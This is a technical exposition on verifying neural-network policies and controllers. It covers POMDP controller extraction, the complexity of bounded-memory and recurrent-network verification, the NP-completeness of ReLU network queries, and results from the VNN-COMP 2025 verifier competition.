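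The table below compares some of the extracted controllers with the method of *Counterexample-Guided Strategy Improvement for POMDPs Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019), which uses hand-designed memory, and with the better result from two conventional POMDP solvers. For Maze and Grid, the numbers are expected costs, so lower is better. For Navigation, they are probabilities of reaching a target without hitting an obstacle.

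| Problem | States | Memory values extracted | Extracted controller | Hand-designed memory | Conventional solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 23 | 3 | 13.29 | 14.40 | 12.04 |
| Maze | 38 | 5 | 23.02 | 100.21 | out of memory |
| Grid | 25 | 9 | 5.91 | 6.62 | 5.42 |
| Grid | 625 | 16 | 35.32 | 531.05 | out of memory |
| Navigation | 10,000 | 8 | 0.90 | 0.85 | out of memory |
| Navigation | 160,000 | 9 | 0.98 | 0.96 | out of memory |

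The largest problem took a little over two hours, including ten rounds of retraining, and its product has at most 1.44 million states. Carr and colleagues describe their results as within 2% of the optimum. That fits their smallest problems, but the costs for the 23-state maze and the 25-state grid are 10% and 9% above the solver's. For problems that no solver finished, it is unclear how far the results are from the optimum.

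Hudák and colleagues apply the same idea to larger environments. They train a recurrent network by reinforcement learning, record its behaviour, and train a second network to imitate it with a fixed number of memory values. They then extract a controller from the second network, and Storm evaluates it exactly. Training takes about 23 minutes and extraction takes 2 to 8 minutes. For comparison, they gave 30 minutes to SAYNT, a solver that combines partial exploration of beliefs with a search over controllers. The extracted controllers below have three memory values. The first three rows give probabilities and the last two give rewards, so higher is better throughout.

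| Problem | States | Observations | Recurrent network (simulated) | Extracted controller (verified) | SAYNT (verified) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 130,000 | 21,000 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Evade | 314,000 | 158,000 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Drone | 520,000 | 889 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Network | 117,000 | 3,700 | −12.56 | −12.71 | −16.12 |
| Rocks | 11,000 | 2,700 | −48.17 | −48.70 | −36.91 |

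The product for the drone problem has at most 1.56 million states. Storm's bounds on the best possible policy for a drone were still as far apart as 0.79 and 0.98 in the largest environment, which had 2,557 states. Fixing the policy thus allows exact answers for environments about 200 times as large, although the question is easier.

It is somewhat surprising that three memory values are enough. In Evade, this is partly because the agent sees nearly everything, with one observation for every two states on average. The drone problem has almost 600 states per observation, so it is a better test of memory, and there the controller loses 0.03.

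Extraction can also fail to preserve what the network has learned. Hudák and colleagues trained policies for whole families of environments and judged each controller by its worst result in the family. In one family of 7,056 environments, the extracted controller fell further behind the network as the network improved. When they trained the imitating network without restricting its memory to a few values, it matched the original, so the restriction had caused the loss.

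An older extraction method, Alergia, starts with a tree of all recorded histories and merges branches whose continuations are similar. It produced between 4 and 20 memory values for these single environments, and verification took up to six times as long.

Like the guarantee for a distilled policy, all these guarantees apply only to the extracted controller, not to the recurrent network.

### Searching for a controller with bounded memory

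One can ask whether any controller with at most m memory values meets a requirement, without first training a network. This question covers more than a single fixed policy but not all possible policies.

Limiting a policy's memory can worsen the best achievable result. In a fully observable MDP, the best policy for reaching a target needs no memory, and Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that finitely many memory values suffice even for richer temporal properties. In a POMDP, an optimal policy may need infinitely many memory values.

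For deterministic controllers, the search is finite but enormous. With 4 actions, 10 observations and 8 memory values, each of the 80 combinations of memory value and observation allows 32 responses, so there are 32^80 controllers, or about 10^120. If the controller may act at random, there are infinitely many. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete*, give the complexity for POMDPs with listed states:

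| Does some policy reach the target … | Any policy | Constant amount of memory |
|---|---|---|
| with probability 1? | EXPTIME-complete | NP-complete |
| with probability arbitrarily close to 1? | Undecidable | NP-complete |
| with at least a given probability below 1? | Undecidable | ETR-complete |

ETR, the existential theory of the reals, covers problems that reduce to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Polynomials appear because the controller's probabilities are now unknown, and the equations for the product multiply them by the unknown probabilities of reaching the target. ETR is at least as hard as NP, and whether it lies inside NP is a major open question. The problem in the last row remains ETR-complete even for controllers with no memory.

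The NP-completeness of the middle row was the new result in 2024. Asadi and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that receives no useful observations and can either wait or commit. Suppose that each wait has a probability of 1/2 of making the environment ready, and that it then stays ready. Committing leads to the target if the environment is ready and to a dead end if not. A policy without memory that commits with probability ε in each step succeeds with probability

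(1 − ε) / (1 + ε).

The probability is 0.98 for ε = 0.01 and 0.998 for ε = 0.001, but it drops to 0 for ε = 0 because the agent never commits. A single policy therefore cannot prove that the agent can get arbitrarily close to certainty.

Asadi and colleagues give each action a rank. An action of rank k has a probability proportional to ε^k, so here waiting has rank 0 and committing has rank 1. They prove that if policies without memory can get arbitrarily close to certainty, there is a short list of ranks that shows this, and a program can check the list in polynomial time. The result extends to any constant number of memory values, but it is not useful for a recurrent network with 2^1024 of them.

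Someone who only needs one good controller can accept an incomplete search. Training may miss the best controller, and its failure does not prove that other policies would fail. But the success probability of any controller it produces can be computed exactly.

### Memory without a limit

Undecidability returns for a fixed policy if its memory is unlimited. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets*, proved that recurrent networks with rational weights can simulate every Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. About 1,000 units are enough to run any program.

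A single number of unlimited precision can store any amount of data. In a standard encoding, a stack of bits b_1, b_2, b_3, … with b_1 on top becomes the number

q = (2b_1 + 1)/4 + (2b_2 + 1)/4² + (2b_3 + 1)/4³ + …

For example, a stack with 1 on top of 0 becomes 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. Let clip(x) be x limited to the range from 0 to 1, which two ReLU units can compute as ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1). The stack operations are then simple:

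- The top bit is clip(4q − 2).
- Adding a bit b changes q to q/4 + (2b + 1)/4.
- Removing the top bit b changes q to 4q − (2b + 1).

Two such stacks can represent the memory of a Turing machine, one for everything to the left of its current position and one for the rest. Other units record which instruction comes next.

This network can serve as a policy that outputs "stop" if the simulated program ever halts. The environment needs only two states, an initial state and a target, with "stop" leading from the first to the second. An algorithm that could determine whether such a fixed policy reaches the target would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The induced Markov chain is infinite because the numbers in the hidden state can take infinitely many values. On a real machine, the encoding uses two binary digits for every stored bit, so a number with 16 binary digits holds a stack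 of eight bits.

Bollig (2026) proves in *Verification of Neural Networks* that no algorithm can decide, for every recurrent network with ReLU hidden units, whether some sequence of input letters produces an output of at least 1/2. If such an output signals an alarm, a designer might ask this question to check that an agent never raises one, whatever it observes.

The proof reuses the probabilistic finite automata behind the undecidability of POMDPs. Each hidden unit stores the exact probability that the automaton is in one particular state. Bollig first splits the automaton's states so that only one letter leads to each of them. If p_ji is the probability of moving from state i to state j when that letter comes, unit j computes

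h′_j = ReLU(Σ_i p_ji · h_i + c_j − 1),

where c_j is 1 if the latest letter is the one that leads to state j, and 0 otherwise. When the letter matches, the last two terms cancel and the unit holds the new probability. Otherwise c_j is 0 and the ReLU receives a probability minus 1, which is never positive, so it returns 0. The hidden state is thus exactly the belief of an agent that receives no observations, and the output unit compares the probability of acceptance with a threshold.

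Bollig concludes that most non-trivial verification tasks for recurrent networks are also undecidable, so suitable restrictions or abstractions are needed. This applies to networks that calculate with exact fractions, which get longer with every domino in the domino construction. A network that rounds to 16 bits soon gives the same value to different rows, and a finite graph search can in principle answer any question about such a network.

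Unlimited memory does not make every policy hard to verify. For example, an agent might count its steps forever but use only whether the count is even or odd. It then behaves exactly like a controller with two memory values.

### Opponents who see only part of the situation

The environment may contain other decision-makers, such as drivers or attackers, whose behaviour nobody knows in advance. A guarantee must then hold for every strategy they might use, even though the agent's own policy is fixed.

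If a single opponent sees everything, including the agent's memory, the product of environment and controller is an MDP in which the opponent chooses the actions, and linear programming finds the worst case. But many real opponents see only part of the situation, which makes the worst case much harder to find.

*Quantitative Model Checking Revisited*, by Giro and D'Argenio, describes an example in which one man tosses a coin and hides it while another guesses the result. The probability of a correct guess is 1/2, but a standard model checker returns a maximum of 1 because it includes strategies in which the guess depends on the hidden coin. Giro and D'Argenio call a strategy distributed if every participant decides using only the information available to him. They prove that no algorithm can compute the highest probability of reaching a set of states under distributed strategies, or even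 approximate it to within a given error.

Their proof again starts from probabilistic finite automata. For a single opponent, the POMDPs from the domino puzzle show why fixing the agent's policy does not make the problem decidable. If an attacker chooses the dominoes without seeing the state, and reaching the target counts as damage, then it is undecidable whether some attack causes damage with probability above a threshold, even when the agent does nothing.

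As with any POMDP, the standard calculation gives a valid upper bound, but for secrets this bound is useless. Suppose an agent protects a random four-digit code and locks after three wrong guesses. The standard calculation assumes the attacker can see the code, so it gives a bound of 1, while a real attacker succeeds with probability 3/10,000. The limit on guesses makes the true maximum computable here.

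In a later paper, *Distributed probabilistic input/output automata*, Giro and D'Argenio describe a way to tighten the bounds by repeatedly applying standard model checking and using counterexamples to refine the analysis.

### The objection that computers are finite

Every physical computer has finite memory, so every reachability question about a fixed policy in a finite environment is decidable. A deterministic machine with 1,024 bits of memory must halt or repeat an earlier configuration within 2^1024 steps, so one could run it until it does. At 10^18 steps per second, however, this could take more than 10^290 seconds. An agent that can write to a one-terabyte disk has up to 2^(8 trillion) possible memory values. For such agents, decidability is of little practical help, because a general algorithm exists but could not finish in any feasible time.

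With finite memory, the answer also depends on the machine. A program may run out of memory and stop harmlessly on a computer with 8 GB, but continue and do damage on one with 16 GB. A proof that covers every memory size has to address the program running with unlimited memory, and no algorithm can decide for every such program whether it does damage.

The objection is weaker for opponents. An opponent's memory is also finite, but the verifier does not know how large it is. A proof that no opponent with 8 memory values can succeed does not rule out success with 9. Any limit high enough to cover a person with a computer is far too large for an exhaustive search over strategies. The upper bound for an all-seeing opponent does not require such a limit, because it holds regardless of how much the opponent can remember.

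## Why is exact verification of a neural network NP-complete?

When a claim covers a whole region of inputs, such as all the patients who fall between the averages in the sepsis study, the verifier has to analyse the network itself rather than just run it on single states.

### A question about a region

A ReLU network with h hidden layers turns an input x into an output N(x) by computing

y_1 = ReLU(W_1 x + b_1), y_2 = ReLU(W_2 y_1 + b_2), …, N(x) = W_{h+1} y_h + b_{h+1}.

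The matrices W_i contain the weights and the vectors b_i contain constants called biases, all of which are rational numbers. ReLU acts on each entry of its input vector separately.

A network verification query consists of such a network, a list of linear inequalities on the input and another list on the output. The question is whether some input satisfies the first list while its output satisfies the second. The second list usually describes something that must not happen, so the desired answer is "no".

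In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) use such queries to test networks for aircraft collision avoidance, which score every possible manoeuvre and choose the one with the lowest score. They call a network locally robust at an input x if it makes the same choice for every input whose coordinates all lie within δ of those of x. To check this, one asks for every other manoeuvre whether it scores lower than the one chosen at x anywhere in this box.

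### Guessing which units are active

Let z be the input to a ReLU unit and y its output. The unit is either active, with z ≥ 0 and y = z, or inactive, with z ≤ 0 and y = 0. Each case consists of a linear equation and a linear inequality, and the two cases agree at z = 0.

Once we know which units are active, the query is a linear program, which we can solve in polynomial time. This puts the problem in NP. The short proof of a "yes" answer is one bit per unit, recording whether that unit is active, and we check it by solving the linear program.

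For a small example, take a network from Bollig's lecture notes that computes the larger of two numbers:

N(x_1, x_2) = ReLU(x_1 − x_2) + ReLU(x_2) − ReLU(−x_2).

Suppose we want to know whether the output can reach 1.5 when both inputs lie between 0 and 1. Three units have eight patterns of activity, but x_2 is never negative in this region, so we can treat the second unit as active and the third as inactive. Only the first unit is undecided, which leaves two patterns to check with one linear program each. The output is x_1 if the first unit is active and x_2 if it is not. Neither can exceed 1, so the output cannot reach 1.5.

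In general, k undecided units require solving up to 2^k linear programs. The collision avoidance networks have 300 units each, and 2^300 is about 2 × 10^90. But if the region leaves only ten units undecided, 1,024 linear programs are enough. Sälzer and Lange (2021) point out in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* that the query takes polynomial time for networks with a bounded number of ReLU units.

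A "no" answer generally has no such short proof, because proving it requires ruling out every pattern. Deciding whether a network is safe is therefore coNP-complete.

### Translating a formula into a network

To prove that the problem is also NP-hard, Katz and colleagues translate logical formulas into networks. They start from 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which a formula is a list of clauses that must all be true. Each clause joins three variables or negated variables by "or". An example from Sälzer and Lange, with renamed variables, is

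(A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C) and (not B or C or D).

The network has one input per variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Negation turns x into 1 − x. A clause whose three terms have the values p, q and r becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r).

If all three terms are 0, this gives 1 − 1 = 0. If at least one is 1, the ReLU returns 0 and the clause equals 1, no matter how many terms are true. The output is the sum of the clause values, so here it has to equal 3.

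This works as long as every input is 0 or 1, but an input region defined by linear inequalities cannot consist of only these two values, because it also contains everything between them. The last row of the table shows what goes wrong:

| A, B, C, D | First clause | Second clause | Third clause | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

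When every input is 1/2, the terms of any clause add up to 3/2, so every clause counts as true and the network would accept even an unsatisfiable formula.

Sälzer and Lange rule out such inputs with two further units for each variable. They compute

ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2 = |x − 1/2| − 1/2,

and the query requires this to be 0. The only solutions are x = 0 and x = 1, while x = 1/2 gives −1/2.

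With this addition, the answer to the query is "yes" exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula. A formula with n variables and m clauses needs 2n + m ReLU units, or 11 in the example. The translation takes polynomial time, so the network query is NP-hard.

### Errors in the first proofs

The NP-completeness theorem is usually credited to Katz and colleagues. Sälzer and Lange see no reason to doubt the result, but they found errors in both halves of the original proof, membership in NP and NP-hardness.

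Katz and colleagues tried to force the inputs close to 0 or 1. For a small number ε, their extra units compute

ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε),

and the result has to lie between 0 and ε. They believed that this leaves only inputs within ε of 0 or 1. With ε = 0.1, however, x = 0 gives 0.1, x = 1/2 gives 0 and x = 1 gives 0.1. Every input between 0 and 1 passes, so the condition excludes nothing.

For example, the eight different clauses on three variables cannot all be satisfied together, because each rules out a different one of the eight assignments. But in the original construction, the input (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) meets all the conditions.

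The other error concerns membership in NP. Katz and colleagues used the input itself as the proof, since anyone can run the network on it and check the output. But the proof has to be short, and they did not show that a suitable input with a reasonable number of digits always exists. The list of active units avoids this problem. In a longer version of their paper, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), Sälzer and Lange add that the input also works, because if a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one whose length is polynomial in the length of the program.

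Katz and colleagues later published an extended version of their paper. According to Sälzer and Lange, it repairs the translation in a slightly different way but still has the gap in the membership proof. Sälzer and Lange also reject a 2018 proof by Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska, which treats every negative number as "false". This fails because −3 and −1 then both mean "false", but adding 2 makes −1 positive and leaves −3 negative.

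### Small and simple networks are hard too

One might hope that the problem becomes easy for simple networks, but a single hidden layer is enough to make it hard. For each clause j, let s_j(x) be the sum of its three terms. Sälzer and Lange combine everything into one output:

f(x) = Σ_i |x_i − 1/2| − Σ_j ReLU(1 − s_j(x)).

The query is whether f(x) can equal n/2 when all n inputs lie between 0 and 1. The first sum is at most n/2 and reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1. The second sum subtracts a positive amount for each false clause. The output is therefore n/2 exactly when the inputs encode a satisfying assignment. In the example with four variables, the assignment 0, 1, 1, 0 gives 2, while 1, 0, 1, 0 gives 1.

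This network has one hidden layer and one output, and its specifications only bound individual numbers. Sälzer and Lange show that several other restrictions do not help either:

- All weights and biases may come from a set of three values −c, 0 and d, for any positive fractions c and d.
- Without the value 0, two values −c and c are enough, but the specifications then need inequalities that involve several variables.
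- Every unit may have at most two incoming connections with nonzero weight.

They conclude that a practically relevant class of networks with a polynomial-time algorithm is unlikely to exist.

*Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) proves that verification is NP-complete even for narrow networks, with four inputs and at most four units per layer. Such a network cannot have one input per variable, so one number has to hold a whole list of bits. The proof uses the encoding described above for recurrent networks with unlimited memory, which writes each bit as a base-4 digit, 1 for "false" and 3 for "true". The network reads the digits one at a time as the number passes through its layers.

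The numbers between valid encodings again cause difficulty. An input region also contains numbers with the digits 0 or 2, which encode nothing. Bournez and colleagues prove that any continuous function that maps every number in such a region to a valid encoding must map them all to the same one. ReLU networks are continuous, so they cannot correct invalid inputs, but they can detect them. One of the four numbers passed from layer to layer starts at 0 and becomes positive as soon as an invalid digit appears, and the query requires it to be 0 at the end.

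Even a single input is enough if the network can be arbitrarily deep. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, prove that it is then NP-hard to decide whether the output is ever positive. One can see how a deep network makes a single number complicated by applying the function

t(x) = 2 · ReLU(x) − 4 · ReLU(x − 1/2)

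repeatedly. On the interval from 0 to 1, it rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so its graph has two straight pieces. Applying it twice gives four pieces, and applying it 20 times gives about a million, although the network has only 40 units.

### Few inputs and few layers

The problem becomes easier if the number of inputs and the number of layers are both fixed. Each unit in the first hidden layer switches between active and inactive along a line if there are two inputs, a plane if there are three, and a hyperplane in general. A hundred lines divide the plane into at most 5,051 pieces. A layer of 100 units with two inputs therefore has at most 5,051 activity patterns, not counting those that occur only on the lines themselves, out of 2^100 conceivable ones. With five inputs, the maximum is about 79 million.

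Froese and colleagues describe the resulting algorithm:

1. List the pieces into which the first layer divides the input space. On each piece, the output of this layer is a linear function (plus a constant).
2. Within each piece, the units of the next layer also switch along hyperplanes. Divide the piece accordingly, and repeat this for every layer.
3. On each final piece, the whole network is linear. Solve a linear program for every inequality in the specification of the allowed outputs.

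With d inputs and h hidden layers of n units, there are at most about n^(h·d) pieces. This bound is polynomial in n when h and d are fixed, but the exponent can be large. For five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units, the bound is 50^30, or about 10^51, which is far less than 2^300 but still too many to enumerate. The value of d is small for a controller that reads a few sensors, but in the thousands for a policy that reads camera images.

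Verification would be much faster if the number of inputs, d, did not appear in the exponent of n. For d = 10 and n = 1,000, an algorithm that needs 2^d · n² steps takes about a billion steps, while one that needs n^d steps takes 10^30. Problems with algorithms that keep d out of the exponent of n are called fixed-parameter tractable in d. Froese and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, network verification is not fixed-parameter tractable in d, even with one hidden layer.

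The proof translates the following puzzle into a network. There are k teams, and some people know each other. Can we choose one person from each team so that the people chosen all know each other? The network has only k inputs, one for each team, and each input is the number of the person chosen from that team. The people are numbered 1, 2, 4, 8, 13, 21 and so on, so that no two pairs have the same sum.

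Three ReLU units produce each spike in the network's output. The output rises by 1 where an input equals the number of someone in its team, and by another 1 where the inputs of two teams add up to the sum of the numbers of two members who know each other. If persons 2 and 8 know each other, for example, the output spikes wherever the inputs of their teams add up to 10, and no other pair's numbers add up to 10. The highest possible output is k + k(k − 1)/2 if the puzzle has a solution, and at least 1 less if it does not. For three teams, the highest output is 6 with a solution and at most 5 without one.

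Finding such a group is a standard problem, and nobody expects an algorithm much faster than trying all combinations. Froese and colleagues assume the exponential time hypothesis, under which the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. Under this assumption, the exponent in any algorithm's running time must grow in proportion to the number of inputs when the number of layers is fixed, and in proportion to the number of layers when the number of inputs is fixed. Listing all the pieces is therefore close to the best possible method in the worst case.

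Some questions about a network are easier to answer when it has few inputs. One is whether a layer is injective, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that deciding this for a single ReLU layer is coNP-complete but fixed-parameter tractable. For d inputs, the known algorithm's running time is (d + 1)^d times a polynomial, and with five inputs the first factor is only 7,776. Froese and colleagues show that this advantage disappears with a second hidden layer.

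### Approximate answers

A rough estimate of the highest output is no easier to compute than an exact answer, as the network f with one hidden layer shows. Suppose that no assignment satisfies the formula, and let δ_i be the distance from x_i to the nearer of 0 and 1. The first sum in f is then n/2 minus the sum of all δ_i. Rounding the inputs gives an assignment, which makes some clause false. Before rounding, the three terms of this clause were equal to the δ_i of their variables, so the clause subtracts at least 1 minus these three numbers. Therefore, f is at most n/2 − 1.

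The highest output is thus n/2 for a satisfiable formula and at most n/2 − 1 for any other. An estimate with an error below 1/2 would be enough to distinguish the two cases. Multiplying the output by 1,000 widens the gap to 1,000, so allowing a larger fixed error does not make the problem easier.

Allowing a relative error does not make the problem easier. If we subtract n/2 − 1 from the output, its maximum is 1 for a satisfiable formula and at most 0 otherwise. Even an estimate that may be wrong by a factor of a million distinguishes these cases. Froese and colleagues prove in general that approximating the maximum to within any factor is NP-hard.

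Another useful quantity is the smallest change to an input that alters the network's decision. The size of a change can be measured by adding up the absolute changes to the individual input values. Weng and colleagues proved in 2018 that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate this minimum size to within a factor of 0.99 · ln n for a network with n units. For 10,000 units, this factor is about 9.

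The Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the output can change, can also be used for verification. If the output is 2 above a threshold and changes by at most 10 per unit of distance, it stays above the threshold for all inputs within a distance of 0.2. But computing the Lipschitz constant is NP-hard too, and approximating it to within any constant factor is also NP-hard for networks with two hidden layers.

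These results rule out fast algorithms whose estimates are always close to the true value, but not fast algorithms that give a correct upper bound on the output that is sometimes far too high. Many practical verifiers start from such bounds.

### Rounded numbers

Deployed networks often store numbers with 8 bits or fewer. Such a network computes a slightly different function from the same network with exact fractions, so a proof about one may not hold for the other.

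Rounding does not make the problem easy. If the inputs are whole numbers, requiring them to lie between 0 and 1 leaves only those two values. The clauses then need only numbers from −2 to 3, which fit in a few bits.

With 8-bit numbers, the problem also stays in NP, because the input is now a short proof. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić proved in 2021 that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard, but their theorem allows specifications in a logic for bit vectors (strings of bits of a given length) in which the length is written as a number. A ten-digit number can specify a length of a billion bits, so an input can be exponentially longer than the query. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect that verifying a network with ordinary 8-bit arithmetic is harder than NP.

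### Smooth activation functions

Instead of ReLU, many networks use smooth functions such as the sigmoid σ(x) = e^x / (e^x + 1) or tanh. These functions have no linear pieces to guess, and no one knows whether any algorithm can answer every query about such networks exactly.

*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) connects this to a problem that Alfred Tarski posed in the 1950s. Tarski had found an algorithm that decides every statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication and comparisons. He asked whether there is also an algorithm for statements that can include the exponential function, and the question is still open.

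An algorithm for Tarski's problem would also settle network queries, since one can write y = σ(x) as y · (e^x + 1) = e^x. Isac and colleagues prove the converse, that an algorithm for all networks that use any combination of ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and ln(ReLU(x) + 1) would solve Tarski's problem.

The difficulty disappears if the verifier may be slightly imprecise. Bournez and colleagues consider a tolerance δ, where the verifier must answer "yes" if some output comes within δ of the forbidden region and "no" if all outputs stay more than 2δ away. If the closest output falls between these distances, either answer is acceptable. A "no" still guarantees that the network never enters the forbidden region, so the tolerance can only cause false alarms.

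In this form, the problem is NP-complete for sigmoid, tanh and all other common smooth activation functions, even when each layer has at most six units. Isac and colleagues cite a similar earlier result for reachability with an error tolerance. So for practical purposes, smooth networks are in the same complexity class as ReLU networks.

### Comparing inputs, and questions about every output

Some properties involve two inputs. A lender may want to show that a network never gives different decisions to two applicants who differ only in gender. The lender can put two copies of the network side by side and search for a pair of such applicants who get different decisions. This is an ordinary query on a network twice the size, so it is still in NP. The same method can check whether a smaller network always makes the same decisions as the one it is meant to replace.

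Other properties mix "for all" and "there exists". For example, a network is surjective if for every possible output there exists an input that produces it. Bollig shows that an algorithm can decide every property of ReLU networks that combines these quantifiers with linear inequalities. It is not yet clear how much harder a property becomes to decide with each switch between "for all" and "there exists".

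Deciding whether a network with a single output is surjective is no harder than answering an ordinary query. Froese and colleagues use the fact that the network is surjective exactly when, with all its biases set to zero, its output is positive for some input and negative for another.

### Counting the bad inputs

All these questions are about whether a bad input exists. For an agent in a random environment, the probability of a bad input may matter more, and it can be much harder to compute exactly.

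Deciding whether an output is possible differs from finding its probability even without any ReLU units. Suppose a network has four inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs their sum with weights 3, 5, 8 and 13. We can easily decide whether the output can be at least 16, because setting every input to 1 gives the largest output. To find the probability of this for random inputs, we have to count the input combinations that give at least 16. Of the 16 possible combinations, eight do, and six give at least 17, so exactly two give 16, namely 3 + 13 and 3 + 5 + 8.

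Anyone who can count in this way can therefore determine whether some of the given numbers add up to a given total, which is an NP-complete problem for long lists of large numbers. The counting problem is one of the hardest in #P, the class of problems that involve counting the short proofs for a question in NP. People generally believe that the hardest problems in #P are much harder than those in NP. If the inputs are real numbers spread evenly over a box, the probability is a volume, and Dyer and Frieze proved in 1988 that computing it exactly is also #P-hard for a single linear inequality.

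Deciding whether more than half of all 0/1 inputs lead to a bad output is PP-complete, because for the network built from clauses this means deciding whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a formula. Evaluating a short plan in a factored environment is PP-complete for the same reason. Bournez and colleagues mention that their earlier work gives counting results of this kind for networks with only three or four units per layer.

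If an estimate is good enough, however, finding the probability of a bad input becomes easier than deciding whether one exists, because we can estimate the probability by sampling random inputs, just as we can simulate runs of a fixed policy. But if only one input out of 2^100 is bad, the sample will almost certainly miss it.

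## How far do network verifiers get in spite of NP-completeness?

A verifier may have to check exponentially many patterns of active and inactive units to answer a query about a network exactly. It can often skip most of them, because any upper bound on the output that lies below the permitted limit is enough for a proof.

### Bounding the output

A network can compute y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) with two separate units, for x between −1 and 1. Its output is always 0, but a program that analyses one unit at a time doesn't detect this.

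The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which computes a lowest and a highest value for each unit in turn. Both units have outputs between 0 and 1, so y lies between −1 and 1. These bounds are correct but loose, because the method ignores that both units receive the same x.

Linear bounds keep track of x. If the input z of a ReLU unit lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u, then

α · z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u · (z − l) / (u − l)

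for any α between 0 and 1. Using the upper bound for the first unit and the lower bound for the second gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − α · x = 1/2 + (1/2 − α) · x.

With α = 0 or α = 1, the right-hand side can be as large as 1, which is no better than the interval bound. With α = 1/2, x cancels and the bound is 1/2. In a deeper network, the program substitutes such inequalities layer by layer, from the output back to the inputs. This method, called bound propagation, takes polynomial time.

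Other tools use zonotopes, which describe each value as a linear function of the inputs plus separate error terms. In the example, ReLU(x) equals x/2 + 1/4 with an error of at most 1/4. Subtracting the two units leaves only their errors, so y lies between −1/2 and 1/2.

### Splitting into cases

If the bound is too loose, the program can split the region. For x ≥ 0, both units are active and y = x − x = 0. For x ≤ 0, both are inactive and y is again 0. One split on the sign of x therefore gives the exact answer.

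Branch and bound turns this into a general procedure:

1. Search for a counterexample, for example by repeatedly changing the input in the direction that moves the output towards the forbidden region.
2. If there is none in sight, compute a bound for the whole region. If the bound proves the property, stop.
3. Otherwise split the region, either by halving the range of one input or by treating one undecided unit as active in one part and inactive in the other.
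4. Repeat the procedure for each part.

In the worst case, the program splits on every undecided unit and ends up with the 2^k linear programs described earlier. But if 20 units are undecided and the bounds are tight enough after five splits on every branch, it needs only 32 parts instead of about a million.

The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these methods and runs them on graphics processors. The α stands for the slopes in the lower bounds, which it adjusts to make the final bound as tight as possible. The β stands for a way to use the constraint from each split, such as x ≥ 0, in all later bounds. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues) adds a step that uses linear constraints to cut away parts of the region. Another verifier, NeuralSAT, applies conflict-driven clause learning, the method SAT solvers use, to combinations of active and inactive units.

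### What makes a query expensive

The computation time depends mainly on how many units are undecided over the region and how loose their bounds are. If x in the example ranges from −r to r, the linear bound is r/2, so a single calculation proves that y ≤ 0.1 when r is at most 0.2, but a larger region needs a split. If x ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, both units are always active and the linear bound is 0, while the interval bound is still 0.4. A smaller region tends to have fewer undecided units, and it reduces the error for each one that remains.

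The difficulty of a query also depends on the limit being checked, and queries are hardest when the true maximum is close to that limit. For x between −1 and 1, the bound of 1/2 immediately proves that y ≤ 0.6.

Whether splitting input ranges is practical depends on the number of inputs. With five inputs, halving each range four times gives about a million boxes, which a graphics processor can check in large batches. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels gives a network 3,072 inputs, and halving each range once would produce 2^3072 boxes. For images, tools usually split on units instead.

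A larger number of weights makes each bound slower to compute, but does not by itself increase the number of cases.

### The 2025 competition

Developers have compared their verifiers every year since 2020 at the VNN-COMP competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports results for seven tools on 25 benchmarks. A tool receives 10 points for each correct proof or valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

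The time limits for all queries in a benchmark may total at most six hours. The limit per query was 20 seconds for sentence classifiers, 100 seconds for several image benchmarks, 116 seconds for aircraft collision avoidance and 480 seconds for traffic signs.

The regular track had 2,699 queries from 16 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of them (95%), NeuralSAT 2,437 (90%) and PyRAT, a verifier based on zonotopes, 2,092 (78%). PyRAT ran without a graphics processor, which may explain part of the difference.

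One easy benchmark strongly affects these totals. Sentence classifiers with about 4,000 weights account for 1,080 of the queries, and α,β-CROWN solved every one. Without those queries, the shares are 92%, 84% and 69%. α,β-CROWN's answers also include 1,082 counterexamples, so a solved query doesn't necessarily mean a safe network.

### Controllers

The results for control systems are much better than those for image classifiers. A dash means that Kaulen and colleagues list no result.

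| Benchmark | Weights | Inputs | Queries | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu: aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |
| LinearizeNN: taxiing aircraft | 203,000 | 4 | 60 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| cersyve: safety certificates | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 | 100% | 83% | 67% |
| LSNC-ReLU: stability of a drone | 275 | 6 | 80 | 100% | – | – |

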